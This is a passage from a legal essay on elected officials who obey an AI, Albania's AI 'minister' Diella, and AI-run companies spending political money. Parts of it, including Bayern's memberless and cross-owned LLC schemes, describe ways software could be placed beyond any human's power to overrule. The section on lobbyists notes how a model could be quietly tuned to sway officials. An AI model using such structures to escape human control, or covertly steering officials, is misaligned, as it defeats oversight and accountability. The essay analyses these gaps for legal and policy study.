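Remote voting makes it harder to enforce the rule that members cast their own votes. Spain's constitution also forbids members to delegate their votes, but some may vote online when they are ill. In February 2022 Alberto Casero, an opposition deputy voting from home, chose "yes" by mistake on a labour reform that passed by 175 votes to 174. The speaker would not let him correct it, and the Constitutional Court later let the result stand. Parliament counted the vote sent from his account, and would presumably have done the same if software had sent it and nobody had noticed.

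In Britain, the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so a constituent could not sue over Hallam's votes. The House of Commons can discipline him itself, and one of its rules comes close to covering his case. In 1947, after a civil service union sought to end its contract with W. J. Brown, an independent MP whose politics had begun to embarrass it, the Commons resolved that no member may make a "contractual agreement with an outside body" that limits his independence in Parliament. Hallam would be in breach if he had signed such an agreement with Aster's developer. A promise in a leaflet is probably not a contract, and Aster itself is hardly an outside body.

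The Commons could suspend Hallam for a breach. Under the Recall of MPs Act 2015, a suspension of at least ten sitting days triggers a recall petition in the constituency. If a tenth of registered voters sign it within six weeks, the MP loses the seat. Hallam could then stand in the by-election and make the same promise.

Members of the US Congress have similar protection. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause keeps courts from questioning them about their votes, although prosecutors can still charge a member who takes a bribe. House rules forbid a member to authorise "any other person" to cast her vote. The House interprets its own rules and is unlikely to accept the argument that this one doesn't cover software because software is not a person.

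### A town councillor

Keane has no parliamentary privilege, and English courts regularly review what councils do. The Labour majority on the Greater London Council had promised in its manifesto to cut bus and underground fares by a quarter. In *Bromley v Greater London Council* (1982), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled the cut unlawful, mainly because the law on London's transport did not allow it. Several judges also criticised the councillors for treating the manifesto as binding.

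A later case, *R v Waltham Forest, ex parte Baxter* (1987), came closer to Keane's position. At a private party meeting, some Labour councillors in the London borough of Waltham Forest opposed a steep rise in local taxes. They lost, and then voted for the rise in the council chamber. Local taxpayers argued that these councillors had surrendered their judgment to the party. The Court of Appeal upheld the increase. It held that a councillor may give great weight to party loyalty as long as the final decision is her own, but that she fails in her duty if she follows the party blindly.

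Under that rule, Keane may vote with Aster on every item if she considers each time whether to do so. She acts unlawfully if she treats Aster's output as final, as her leaflets promised she would. The Localism Act 2011 bars courts from inferring a closed mind merely from a view that a councillor has already expressed on an issue, but this protection might not cover Keane's promise, which was not a view on any issue. A councillor who secretly followed an AI would be safer in court than Keane, because a challenger would have no such leaflet to use as evidence.

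The company that applied to build the 40 houses could challenge the refusal. If it won, the court would normally quash the decision and send the application back to the council. But a judge has to refuse a remedy when the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. If the council refused permission by 20 votes to 9, Keane's vote made no difference. The decision is most at risk when the council splits evenly, which is also when Aster's supporters would gain most from controlling her vote.

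American courts are more reluctant to examine the reasons behind a local vote. When Fall River, Massachusetts, abolished a department, its only employee, Janet Scott-Harris, sued the mayor and a councillor, alleging that they had acted out of racism and a wish to punish her. The US Supreme Court held in *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998) that local legislators are immune from such suits over legislative acts, whatever their motives. The immunity covered the mayor's signature on the ordinance as well as the councillor's vote. If Victor Miller had become mayor of Cheyenne and signed ordinances on VIC's instructions, a suit against him personally would probably have failed for the same reason. A court could still have struck down an ordinance that was itself unlawful.

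States have room to regulate how officeholders vote. Nevada's ethics commission censured Michael Carrigan, a city councillor in Sparks, for voting on a casino project that involved his campaign manager. Carrigan argued that his vote was protected speech. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Nevada Commission on Ethics v. Carrigan* (2011), because the power a legislator exercises by voting belongs to the people. That ruling would help a state defend a law requiring councillors to decide for themselves how to vote.

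### A mayor

Rahman makes many decisions alone. Under English law, someone who holds a public power generally may not pass it to anybody else unless a statute allows it. The Local Government Act 2000 lets an elected mayor hand functions to the cabinet, one of its members, a committee or a council officer, but that list does not include software.

Courts considered what counts as handing over a power in two cases about cinemas. Middlesex County Council had licensed a cinema on condition that it show only films passed by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), judges held the condition invalid because the council had transferred its power to the board. London's council used a similar condition but kept the right to make exceptions, and in *Mills v London County Council* (1925) the court accepted the condition. The council could routinely follow the board's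 decisions as long as it could still overrule them.

Rahman might reply that she can always overrule Aster, because nothing takes effect until she signs, but a housing minister lost with much the same argument in *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970). A company wanted to dig gravel on farmland, and the minister refused permission under a policy of never allowing it unless the minister of agriculture dropped his objection. The housing minister had signed the refusal and could have decided otherwise. The court still quashed the refusal, because his policy meant that the other minister had really made the decision. Rahman's promise works in the same way, and it covers every subject rather than only gravel.

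British ministers can usually act through civil servants, but the law requires them to exercise some powers personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court overturned the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The detention was unlawful because the law required the Northern Ireland secretary to consider the detention order personally, and a junior minister had done it instead.

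In the United States, the duty to decide personally and the main obstacle to enforcing it both come from a dispute over fees at Kansas City's stockyards. In 1936 the US Supreme Court ruled that an official who decides such a case must consider the evidence himself: "the one who decides must hear". Five years later, in the same dispute, the court said the secretary of agriculture should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Courts still make exceptions when they see strong signs of bad faith. A challenger would have much better evidence against a mayor who has promised on television to obey an AI than against most officials.

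Rahman must also record her reasons for many of her decisions, along with the alternatives she rejected. If she follows Aster's output and then asks it to write the reasons, the document may be fluent and sensible without describing why she acted. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation was contrived. The judges had emails and drafts that did not fit the explanation, and a challenger to Rahman would need similar evidence.

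Data protection law also limits automated decisions about individuals. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. A decision can fall under this rule even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The test in British law is now whether a human was meaningfully involved, and more automated decisions are allowed as long as people can contest them and have a human review them. If Rahman refused someone a hardship payment because of Aster's output, that person could demand a review. These rules would not cover a decision to close a swimming pool, because it isn't about any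 one person.

### Removal, and decisions already made

English voters cannot recall a councillor or a mayor. Under the Localism Act 2011, councils can still censure a member for breaking the code of conduct, but they can no longer suspend her. Obeying Aster is not a ground for disqualification either, so Keane could lose several court cases about her votes and still keep her seat.

Recall is common in American local government, but the rules differ widely. California's constitution lets voters recall an official for any reason, since the "sufficiency of reason is not reviewable". In Washington State, a court must first find that the charges, if true, would amount to misconduct or a breach of the oath. A California officeholder who openly obeyed an AI could therefore lose her seat because voters disliked the idea. Supporters of the arrangement could also use recall to remove a councillor who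 stopped obeying the AI, which gives the promise to obey it some force in places with rules like California's.

If a court or the voters removed a front, her earlier decisions would mostly stand. Under the de facto officer doctrine, the acts of someone who appeared to hold an office remain valid for the public even if she is later found to have had no right to it. Otherwise a flaw in one election could undo years of contracts and licences. The Local Government Act 1972 applies the same principle to English councillors who turn out to be disqualified.

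The doctrine protects decisions from defects in the officeholder's title. Keane's title is sound, so the doctrine would not validate a planning refusal that a court quashed because she had let Aster decide. It also might not help an AI that somehow won a seat under a false name, since the English statute refers to the acts of a "person". American courts also require that the office itself lawfully exist. After Tennessee's courts held that a county's board of commissioners had no lawful existence, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) that the bonds the board had issued were void, because there could be no de facto officer without an office.

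### Albania's virtual minister

A dispute in Albania raised the question of whether an office existed at all. Diella began as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it to his Socialist Party as a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), he promised that public tenders for government contracts would become "100% incorruptible".

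President Bajram Begaj's decrees were more modest. The first, dated September 12, appointed Rama and, in the translation carried by Manila Bulletin (2025), also gave him "responsibility for the creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister". Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported that the president's office described this as a specific function for the prime minister. The second decree appointed the cabinet three days later, and Diella had no entry of its own among the 16 members. The Albanian Government's list of members puts the responsibility beside Rama's name but refers to a virtual ministry, not a virtual minister.

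Critics objected that the constitution has no place for such a minister. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the word "minister" implies a physical person who answers to citizens. On September 18 the government played a video in parliament in which the avatar defended its appointment by arguing that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members walked out. The argument is weak because rules on office rarely need to specify that officeholders are human. Albania's ministers also swear an oath with a hand on the constitution, which suggests that a minister is a physical person.

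Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella in both decrees. On October 8, 2026 the court refused. It accepted much of what the critics had said, holding that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers", in the words of Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The members of parliament lost on jurisdiction. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), which printed the court's announcement, shows that the judges considered three routes and rejected each:

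- The court can review general rules, but the decrees affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute and it had not directly harmed them.
- It can check whether an official was eligible for a constitutional post, but Diella was not a constitutional official, whatever the decrees called it.

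The court gave its full reasoning on November 9. It described the virtual minister as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement, so the rules on who may be a minister did not apply to it. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

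The court let Rama's decrees stand because it found that Diella, which he calls a minister, is not one. His opponents established that the software has no public power, but they could not remove its title. The ruling may be more useful to a company that loses a tender. If officials gave the contract to a rival simply because Diella had ranked it first, the loser could argue that they had transferred their power to a tool, which the court has said is impossible.

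Such a case may have to wait, because Diella does not seem to be deciding tenders yet. In October 2025 the computer specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data or who supervised it. By its first anniversary, investigators were looking into an alleged scheme to rig tenders at the agency that developed it, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). If the allegations are true, they undermine the main argument for Diella, which is that an algorithm can't take a bribe. The people who write and update the algorithm can still be bribed, and a change to how it scores bids would affect every contract at once.

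Rama has since described Diella's future role in two ways. In Paris in November 2026, he said he was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Later that month he presented a new procurement system in which technology would support every step and humans would still make the decisions, according to Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would collect each company's details from more than 40 public registers and oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. Work on the system was only about to start. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

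Formal authority in Albania therefore remains with humans. Rama is responsible for Diella, and officials award the contracts. The practical effect will depend on what officials may do when they prefer a bid other than the one Diella ranks first. If they can choose their own favourite without explanation, the old opportunities for corruption remain, but if they must always accept the ranking, the software effectively makes the decision. A rule that let officials depart from the ranking only with published reasons would avoid both problems, provided they had the time and knowledge to disagree.

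### Husbands who govern in India

Officeholders who act as fronts for other people are already familiar in Indian village government. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 1993 reserved at least a third of village council seats, and a third of council head posts, for women. In many villages, the winning woman's husband then runs the office. People call him the *sarpanch pati*, from the words for village head and husband. He may attend meetings in her place, deal with officials and tell her what to sign.

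The law gives the husband no authority, so he needs his wife's signature much as Aster needs Keane's raised hand. Her election is usually sound, as Keane's is, because she was eligible and the voters chose her. Many voters know about the arrangement, and some probably want it. But Keane chose to obey and can stop whenever she likes, while a wife who defies her husband may face pressure or violence at home. The husband is also easier to deal with than an AI, since officials can send him out of a meeting and police can charge him if he forges her name.

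The woman sometimes still influences decisions under this arrangement. India assigns the reserved posts by rotation, in effect at random, so the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo could compare villages that had to have a woman as head with villages that did not. Their 2004 study of parts of West Bengal and Rajasthan found that villages with reserved posts invested more in drinking water, which women there complained about more often than men did. If husbands had made all the decisions, the two groups of villages should have invested about the same amount. Some of these women must have been using the office themselves, including in places where neighbours assumed that the husband was in charge.

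## Can an AI-run organisation raise and spend political money?

An AI that controls no officeholder could still influence who wins an election. In the United States, a company may spend unlimited money on campaign advertising, and no known federal rule stops it from letting an AI decide how to spend it. The public record would name the company but not the AI. British law is stricter about who may donate, but a company that follows an AI's decisions can still qualify as a donor.

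A political group funded by AI companies is different from one run by AI. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in 2025 with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Human consultants run it and choose which candidates to support, as in any other industry's political group.

### Software is not a "person" in US campaign law

Federal campaign law regulates what "persons" do with money. CustomsMobile's *Person* (2025) reproduces the definition used by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces this law. The definition covers individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations, labour unions and "any other organization, or group of persons". It therefore includes companies but not AI systems.

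This means the law leaves out AI systems rather than barring them. It defines a contribution as something a person gives, and an expenditure as something a person pays for. Suppose Ruth Keane is again an American running for the House of Representatives, and Aster controls a Bitcoin account whose password no human knows. If Aster used the account to buy advertisements for Keane, on a literal reading no person would have made an expenditure, so nobody would have to report one. A court would probably attribute the spending to whoever set Aster up, at least if they had meant it to campaign. If they had only told it to trade currencies, they would have a better defence.

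The definitions in the U.S. Code (2016) do keep an AI out of some roles. A candidate is an "individual" who has raised or spent more than $5,000, and a political committee is a "group of persons" that takes in or spends more than $1,000 in a year. Aster alone can't be either. But three friends who pooled $1,500 to promote the candidates Aster picked could be a committee if electing candidates was their group's main purpose.

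Their committee would need a treasurer, and it could not accept or spend money while the post was vacant. The treasurer, or an agent the treasurer designates, must authorise every payment. The treasurer also signs the committee's reports, and the FEC can fine treasurers personally for reckless or deliberate violations. The law does not require the treasurer to be human, but Aster could not sign a report and answer for it, so in practice the committee would need a human treasurer.

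The law does not require the treasurer to choose which candidates receive money. If Aster selects ten, the treasurer meets her legal duties by checking that each payment is legal, recording it and sending it. Like the nominating officer of a British party, she could be a front for Aster without being a candidate herself.

### Whose money, and whose idea?

A straw donor gives someone else's money in their own name. Federal law forbids this, and also forbids knowingly lending one's name to such a gift or knowingly accepting one. If Aster's developer sent Keane's neighbour $3,500 to pass on to the campaign as her own, both would break the law, even if Aster had come up with the plan. But if the neighbour gave $3,500 of her own because Aster recommended it, she would not be a straw donor, because the ban applies only to disguising whose money it is.

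An AI could direct a lot of money through ordinary donors. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. If 1,000 supporters each gave the maximum to the candidate the AI named, that candidate would receive $3.5 million for a single primary.

When a human fundraiser does something similar, by collecting donations, passing them on and controlling which candidate receives them, the FEC counts the donations against the fundraiser's own limit as well as the donors'. Without this rule, a fundraiser could evade the limit by using other people's allowances. The rule would not apply to Aster because it is not a person and never handles the money. Each supporter can pay the candidate directly.

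Corporations may not give to federal candidates, although they can set up a separate fund that collects voluntary donations from their managers and shareholders. The ban applies whether or not an AI manages the corporation. It also covers a limited liability company (LLC) that has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. The FEC generally treats a gift from any other LLC as coming from its owners.

The law restricts independent spending much less than contributions to candidates. In 2010, *Citizens United* let companies pay for their own political advertising, and a federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit donations to groups that only spend independently. The FEC later allowed companies to give to these groups, which became known as super PACs. An AI-managed corporation therefore can't give money to Keane's campaign, but it can spend any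 amount on advertisements for her as long as it does not coordinate with the campaign.

### The rule against foreign decision-makers

Foreign nationals may not give or spend money in American elections. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), they also may not "direct, dictate, control, or directly or indirectly participate in" anyone else's decisions about election spending or about running a political committee. The current text, on the government's eCFR site, also forbids anyone to knowingly give "substantial assistance" to illegal foreign spending.

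The FEC applied this rule to Barry Zekelman, a Canadian who owned a group of American steel companies. In 2018 one of the companies gave $1.75 million to a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. According to LexBlog, none of the money seemed to come from outside the United States, and the defence argued that an American had the final say. The FEC rejected that argument because a foreign national may not take part in the decision even if a US citizen makes it. The companies agreed to pay $975,000.

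This is stricter than asking who decides when the human and the AI disagree. If Aster were a Canadian consultant, a committee that let him draw up its list of candidates would break the law, even if its American treasurer rejected half the names. Because Aster is software, the committee could legally adopt the whole list without reading it.

No known federal rule restricts AI the way this rule restricts foreigners. Attempts to write AI into the law have come from the states, in bills such as California's SB 1159 and Minnesota's SF 4114.

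An AI system made abroad is not a foreign national. The term covers individuals who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, and foreign organisations, which SVCAF's *foreign nationals* describes as those formed under foreign law or based mainly abroad, and software fits neither category. The system's developer might be a foreign national, however. If staff at a foreign company adjusted a model to recommend certain candidates to an American committee, they would be taking part in the committee's decisions through the model. If the committee had only downloaded a general-purpose model trained abroad, it would be hard to say that the developer had taken part in those decisions. A model that its foreign developer hosts and updates every week falls between these two cases.

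Investigators would then have to find out who had influenced the software, which is harder than finding out who attended a meeting. Regulators already look at the chain of command when a foreign company owns an American one. When the Connecticut State Elections Enforcement Commission considered a US citizen who lobbied for the American subsidiary of a foreign company, it noted that American managers set the lobbying agenda and that the foreign parent did not direct the work day to day. An AI has no managers in that sense, but people write its instructions and decide when to change them.

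Congress could extend the foreign-national rule to AI, but it would need a different justification. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on foreign spending, reasoning that foreign citizens are not part of the political community that governs the country. An American who wants Aster to choose her donations is part of that community, and she could argue that her choice of adviser is her own business.

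### A company with no owners

A human owner can always overrule an AI manager, at least in theory. Shawn Bayern, who proposed putting an algorithm in control of an LLC, has argued that American law already lets such a company have no human owners. His 2014 paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* starts from the observation that Bitcoin lets software do business without a bank account in a human's name. Giving the software a company would also make it, in effect, a legal person.

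Bayern's argument uses LLCs because corporate law is less accommodating. Corporate managers must be natural persons, according to *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, while the managers of other firms may be legal persons such as companies. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member, which is the legal term for an owner.
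2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC. This one says that the company will do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and the computers it runs on to the company.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company then owns the program that controls it. The state can still regulate the company, and people can still sue it, but nobody inside it has the legal power to overrule the program.

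Creating a single-member LLC and giving it property are routine. One objection to the second step is that a promise to do whatever software determines is too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

Most of the dispute is about what happens when the founder leaves. Under a model LLC law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement sets, according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). Bayern reads both limits as defaults that the agreement can change. If that is right, a founder could set the period at a thousand years.

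The lawyer Matthew Scherer asked in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (2016) whether corporate personhood was a good model for AI. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he argued against the memberless company. By Bayern's account, Scherer made three main arguments. First, New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Second, LLC laws assume that either members or managers run the business. Third, even if the words of a statute allowed a company with nobody in it, courts would reject the result as absurd.

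Bayern answers that a definition cannot override the section of the same New York law that says when a memberless company survives. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Bayern addresses the question of absurdity by imagining a robot that uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours find out about the robot. A judge who declared the company void would have to decide who gets the house, and it is unclear whom the purchase has wronged.

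Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But laws like Virginia's exist mainly for companies that lawyers set up in advance and keep until a client needs one. A judge could accept that an LLC may exist before it has an owner and still refuse to let it exist without one permanently. No court is known to have ruled on a company like this.

Bayern also describes ways to get a similar result if the fourth step fails. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Or a company could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to agree to change the operating agreement. If 20 have been paid to vote no, at most 980 can agree, so the software's control is permanent.

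Aster's supporters could spend political money through a simpler arrangement, in which one of them remains the company's only member and approves whatever Aster selects. Bayern considers this arrangement fragile because the member could rewrite the agreement and keep the profits. That is a serious flaw if the aim is to make software independent of humans, but it matters less to people who trust the member and only want Aster to choose the candidates.

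### Would a memberless company have a right to campaign?

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki takes Bayern's argument as a warning. LoPucki argues that an algorithm in control of a company could use the company's rights as its own, and lists spending money on political campaigns among those rights, citing *Citizens United*. Bayern makes no such claim. The 2019 essay covers basic legal abilities, such as owning property, and expressly leaves constitutional rights aside.

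*Citizens United* can be read as either supporting or undermining a right to political spending for a company with no members. The justices described companies as associations of citizens, who do not lose their right to speak by joining together, and a company with no members is not such an association. But the justices also said that political speech is valuable to the people who hear it, whatever its source. On that reasoning, banning the company's advertisements would harm voters even if the company had no rights of its own. The company would probably have a stronger case if it had one human owner, who could claim to be speaking through it.

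LoPucki is more concerned that governments would not know which companies to regulate. Most states let people form companies without saying who owns or controls them, and a company can avoid one state's rules by registering in another. LoPucki expects AI-run companies to do best in crime, where it helps that police cannot arrest an AI. Congress later required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States. Even the original rule required the names of humans, so a company could have complied by naming an owner who followed an AI's instructions.

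Wyoming has dealt with AI control more directly. Its law on decentralised autonomous organisations covers LLCs that can run partly on smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021) let such a company declare itself "algorithmically managed", although it still needed at least one member. The Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished that category. Each company must now state how far algorithms will manage it, and must be able to update its smart contracts. It must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes* shows that these words are still in the law. Any interested party can ask a court to enforce this requirement.

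Of these laws, this one comes closest to testing whether a human is in charge. But it applies only to companies that choose this special status, and Aster's supporters could form an ordinary LLC instead. The meaning of "control" is also unclear. A Wyoming resident who could rewrite the software but always follows it probably legally controls the company, just as Keane would legally hold her seat.

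*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, called an A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. It is meant to make an AI's actions traceable to a person who can answer for them. If A-corps had to identify themselves as such in campaign reports, voters would learn which spenders were AI-run companies, information that no current form provides.

### Following $50,000 through the public record

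Quillon Storage LLC is an invented American company that rents out computer storage. It has one human member, has chosen to be taxed as a corporation, and follows Aster's output in every decision. Two weeks before the election, that output recommends spending $50,000 of the company's profits to help Keane. Quillon could buy online ads itself or give the money to a super PAC that supports her.

If Quillon buys the advertisements, they must carry a notice that it paid for them and that no candidate authorised them. Because the election is less than 20 days away, the company must also report the spending to the FEC within 24 hours. A human has to certify on the report, under penalty of perjury, that the company did not coordinate with Keane.

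| What a voter might want to know | If Quillon buys the advertisements | If Quillon gives to a super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Quillon's name and address | The super PAC paid for the advertisements, and its reports list Quillon as a donor |
| How much, and for whom? | $50,000, the date, the advertising firm and Keane's name | The $50,000 gift and, separately, what the super PAC spent on Keane |
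| Which human signed? | Whoever certified the report | The super PAC's treasurer |
| Who owns Quillon? | Not shown | Not shown, because it is taxed as a corporation |
| Where did Quillon get the money? | Not shown, because it came from customers and not from political donors | Not shown |
| Who decided to spend it? | Not shown | Not shown |

The record would be accurate in both cases, and nobody would have broken the law. A reporter who looked up Quillon might find a website about storage and the address of an agent who receives its post. The operating agreement, which says that Aster decides, is private.

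If Quillon's tax status were different, the super PAC might have to attribute the gift to the human member, though it would have nobody to name if the company had no members. If campaigning became Quillon's main purpose, the company might also have to register as a political committee, appoint a treasurer and report all its income and spending.

The certification could cause more trouble than the missing names. Suppose Keane's campaign also uses Aster to plan its advertising. The FEC treats spending as coordinated if, for example, a firm that recently worked for the candidate uses inside knowledge of her plans to make someone else's advertisements. If Aster had access to the campaign's files while it was advising Quillon, the $50,000 could become an illegal corporate contribution. Two separate copies of Aster could instead reach matching decisions, and the advertisements might fit together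 just as well, without any information passing between the campaign and the company. The human who signed the certification for Quillon might not know which had happened.

### Britain's list of permitted donors

American law lets any person spend independently unless a rule forbids it, but in Britain the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 lets a party accept a donation of more than £500 only from a permissible donor. Permissible donors include people on a UK electoral register, UK-registered companies that do business in the country, trade unions, and associations based there. Aster is not a permissible donor, so a party would have to return any donation from it above that amount.

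A company that Aster managed could still be on it. But a British company must have at least one human director, who has a legal duty to exercise independent judgment. A director who followed Aster automatically might breach this duty, much as a councillor breaches theirs by treating someone else's view as binding. The director owes this duty to the company, though, so if the shareholders also wanted Aster to decide, nobody would have much reason to sue. Shareholders must generally approve in advance political donations of more than £5,000 a year, and the company must publish the names of its directors and main owners. A journalist would therefore find more human names behind a British Quillon than behind an American one, but the records still wouldn't mention Aster.

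In the UK, limited liability partnerships may give an AI-run organisation more freedom than companies do, because their members can themselves be companies. These partnerships can also make political donations. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examined both forms in their study of autonomous businesses in the UK.

Parliament is now tightening the rules because of foreign money. In December 2025, after a court jailed the former politician Nathan Gill for taking bribes, the minister Steve Reed commissioned Philip Rycroft, a retired senior official, to review foreign financial influence. Reed welcomed the review's findings in March (Reed, *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, 2026). In July the government proposed capping donations from people who move to Britain from overseas at £100,000 in the year after they arrive. This followed a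 similar cap on foreign donations, and the same announcement promised action against front companies (Morning Star, *Government to tighten political donation rules*, 2026).

The change most relevant to AI concerns cryptocurrency. A clause that the House of Commons debated on September 2 would treat any donation in cryptoassets as coming from an impermissible donor, according to the text published by UK Parliament. Parties would have to refuse the donation, or whatever part of it was in cryptocurrency, even if the giver was a registered voter. The exemption for small gifts would not apply, and the clause also covers sponsorship, membership fees and payments towards a party's expenses.

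Cryptocurrency is the easiest money for software to hold, because anyone with the password can spend it and no bank checks their identity. The clause would therefore stop an AI from sending a party money straight from its own account. But it applies to the form of the donation, so a company that sold its Bitcoin and gave the party pounds would seem to fall outside it. Kambo (2026), in *A bold first step*, written for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, questioned whether the wording would keep cryptocurrency out of political funding.

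*Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported on November 26 that the House of Lords was still examining the bill and that the Electoral Commission wanted it strengthened. The announced changes concern where the money comes from and what form it takes. A British-owned company with British customers could satisfy such rules and still let an AI choose which party to fund.

### A regulator that could not act

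An American company that wanted to know whether it could let an AI run its political spending would normally ask the FEC for an advisory opinion. The FEC has been unable to give one since spring 2025, because it needs four members to issue opinions or approve enforcement, and resignations and a dismissal left only two of its six seats filled. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026) reported that this was still the case in October, shortly before midterm elections that forecasters expected to be the most expensive on record. The FEC therefore could not have ruled on AI-managed spenders in 2026 before the vote, and no court ruling on them is known.

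The FEC had considered AI once before, after the campaign group Public Citizen asked it in 2023 to write a rule on deepfakes. In September 2024 it declined, but said that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates applies whatever technology someone uses. Under the same approach, Quillon's human member would be answerable for an illegal payment that Aster had recommended, but Quillon would not have to disclose Aster's role, because no existing rule requires disclosure of any adviser's role.

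The Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees to the FEC, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). As of the morning of December 7, the full Senate was expected to confirm them that evening (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). They would join two Democrats and give the FEC exactly the four members it needs for a quorum. Enforcement also takes four votes, so any one member could block a case.

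They would inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, and a staff depleted by departures. The FEC still publishes campaign reports and flags missing data and excessive contributions, and the Justice Department can still prosecute deliberate crimes such as using straw donors. Quillon's $50,000 would trigger none of these checks. Its report would be complete and on time, and an FEC analyst would have no reason to examine it further.

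## Would the law notice a hidden front?

The law would probably not expose an officeholder who secretly obeys an AI, as long as nobody pays her to do it. Legislators in Britain and the United States wrote disclosure rules to reveal money and the people behind it, and an officeholder who chooses to follow software may have no payment or backer to declare.

Suppose Ruth Keane won her seat in Aldermere without mentioning the chatbot Aster in her leaflets. She types each agenda item into Aster and votes as its output recommends. Her only connection with Aster's developer is a monthly subscription, which she pays for herself.

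### Interests and gifts

English councillors must register their jobs, land, shares and contracts with the council, and leaving one out without a reasonable excuse is a crime. They must also register any financial help with their election costs or their expenses as a councillor. Keane pays for her subscription herself, so it doesn't go on the form. If the developer gave her a free account because she was a councillor, that might count as help with her expenses, and the developer would then appear in the register. Mark Sewards declared the AI version of himself in a similar way.

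Some councils ask for more. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, has a model code under which councillors register gifts worth at least £50 and their membership of any body that aims to influence public opinion or policy. If Keane had joined a club called Friends of Aster, she would have to declare it even though no money was involved. The register would then show that she liked Aster, but it wouldn't reveal that she was following its instructions.

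Every English council's code must also be consistent with the seven principles of public life. One of them requires officeholders to avoid "any obligation to people or organisations" that might try to influence their work improperly. A secret promise to the Friends of Aster would break this principle, but a private habit of doing what the software recommends probably would not, because Aster is neither a person nor an organisation.

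Members of the US House of Representatives report their assets, income, debts and outside positions every year, and they generally may not accept a gift worth $50 or more. Discounts and favours count as gifts, so a member could break the rule by letting a company build her a custom version of its AI model for free. Benefits open to the general public don't count, so she may use a free public chatbot.

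### Lobbyists and foreign agents

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act, a lobbyist is an individual whom a client pays to contact federal officials, and Aster is not an individual. Even a human in its position might not have to register, because the Act exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and a member of Congress who consulted Aster would start every conversation herself. Britain's register is narrower, covering consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client, so someone who lobbied only MPs and councillors could stay off it.

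The law applies more easily to the developer. If the developer paid staff to talk to members of Congress about AI bills, they might have to register as lobbyists. But its engineers could instead adjust the model to give favourable answers about data centres, then wait for officials to ask. The engineers would be paid to influence legislation without contacting an official, and it is unclear whether the Act covers that.

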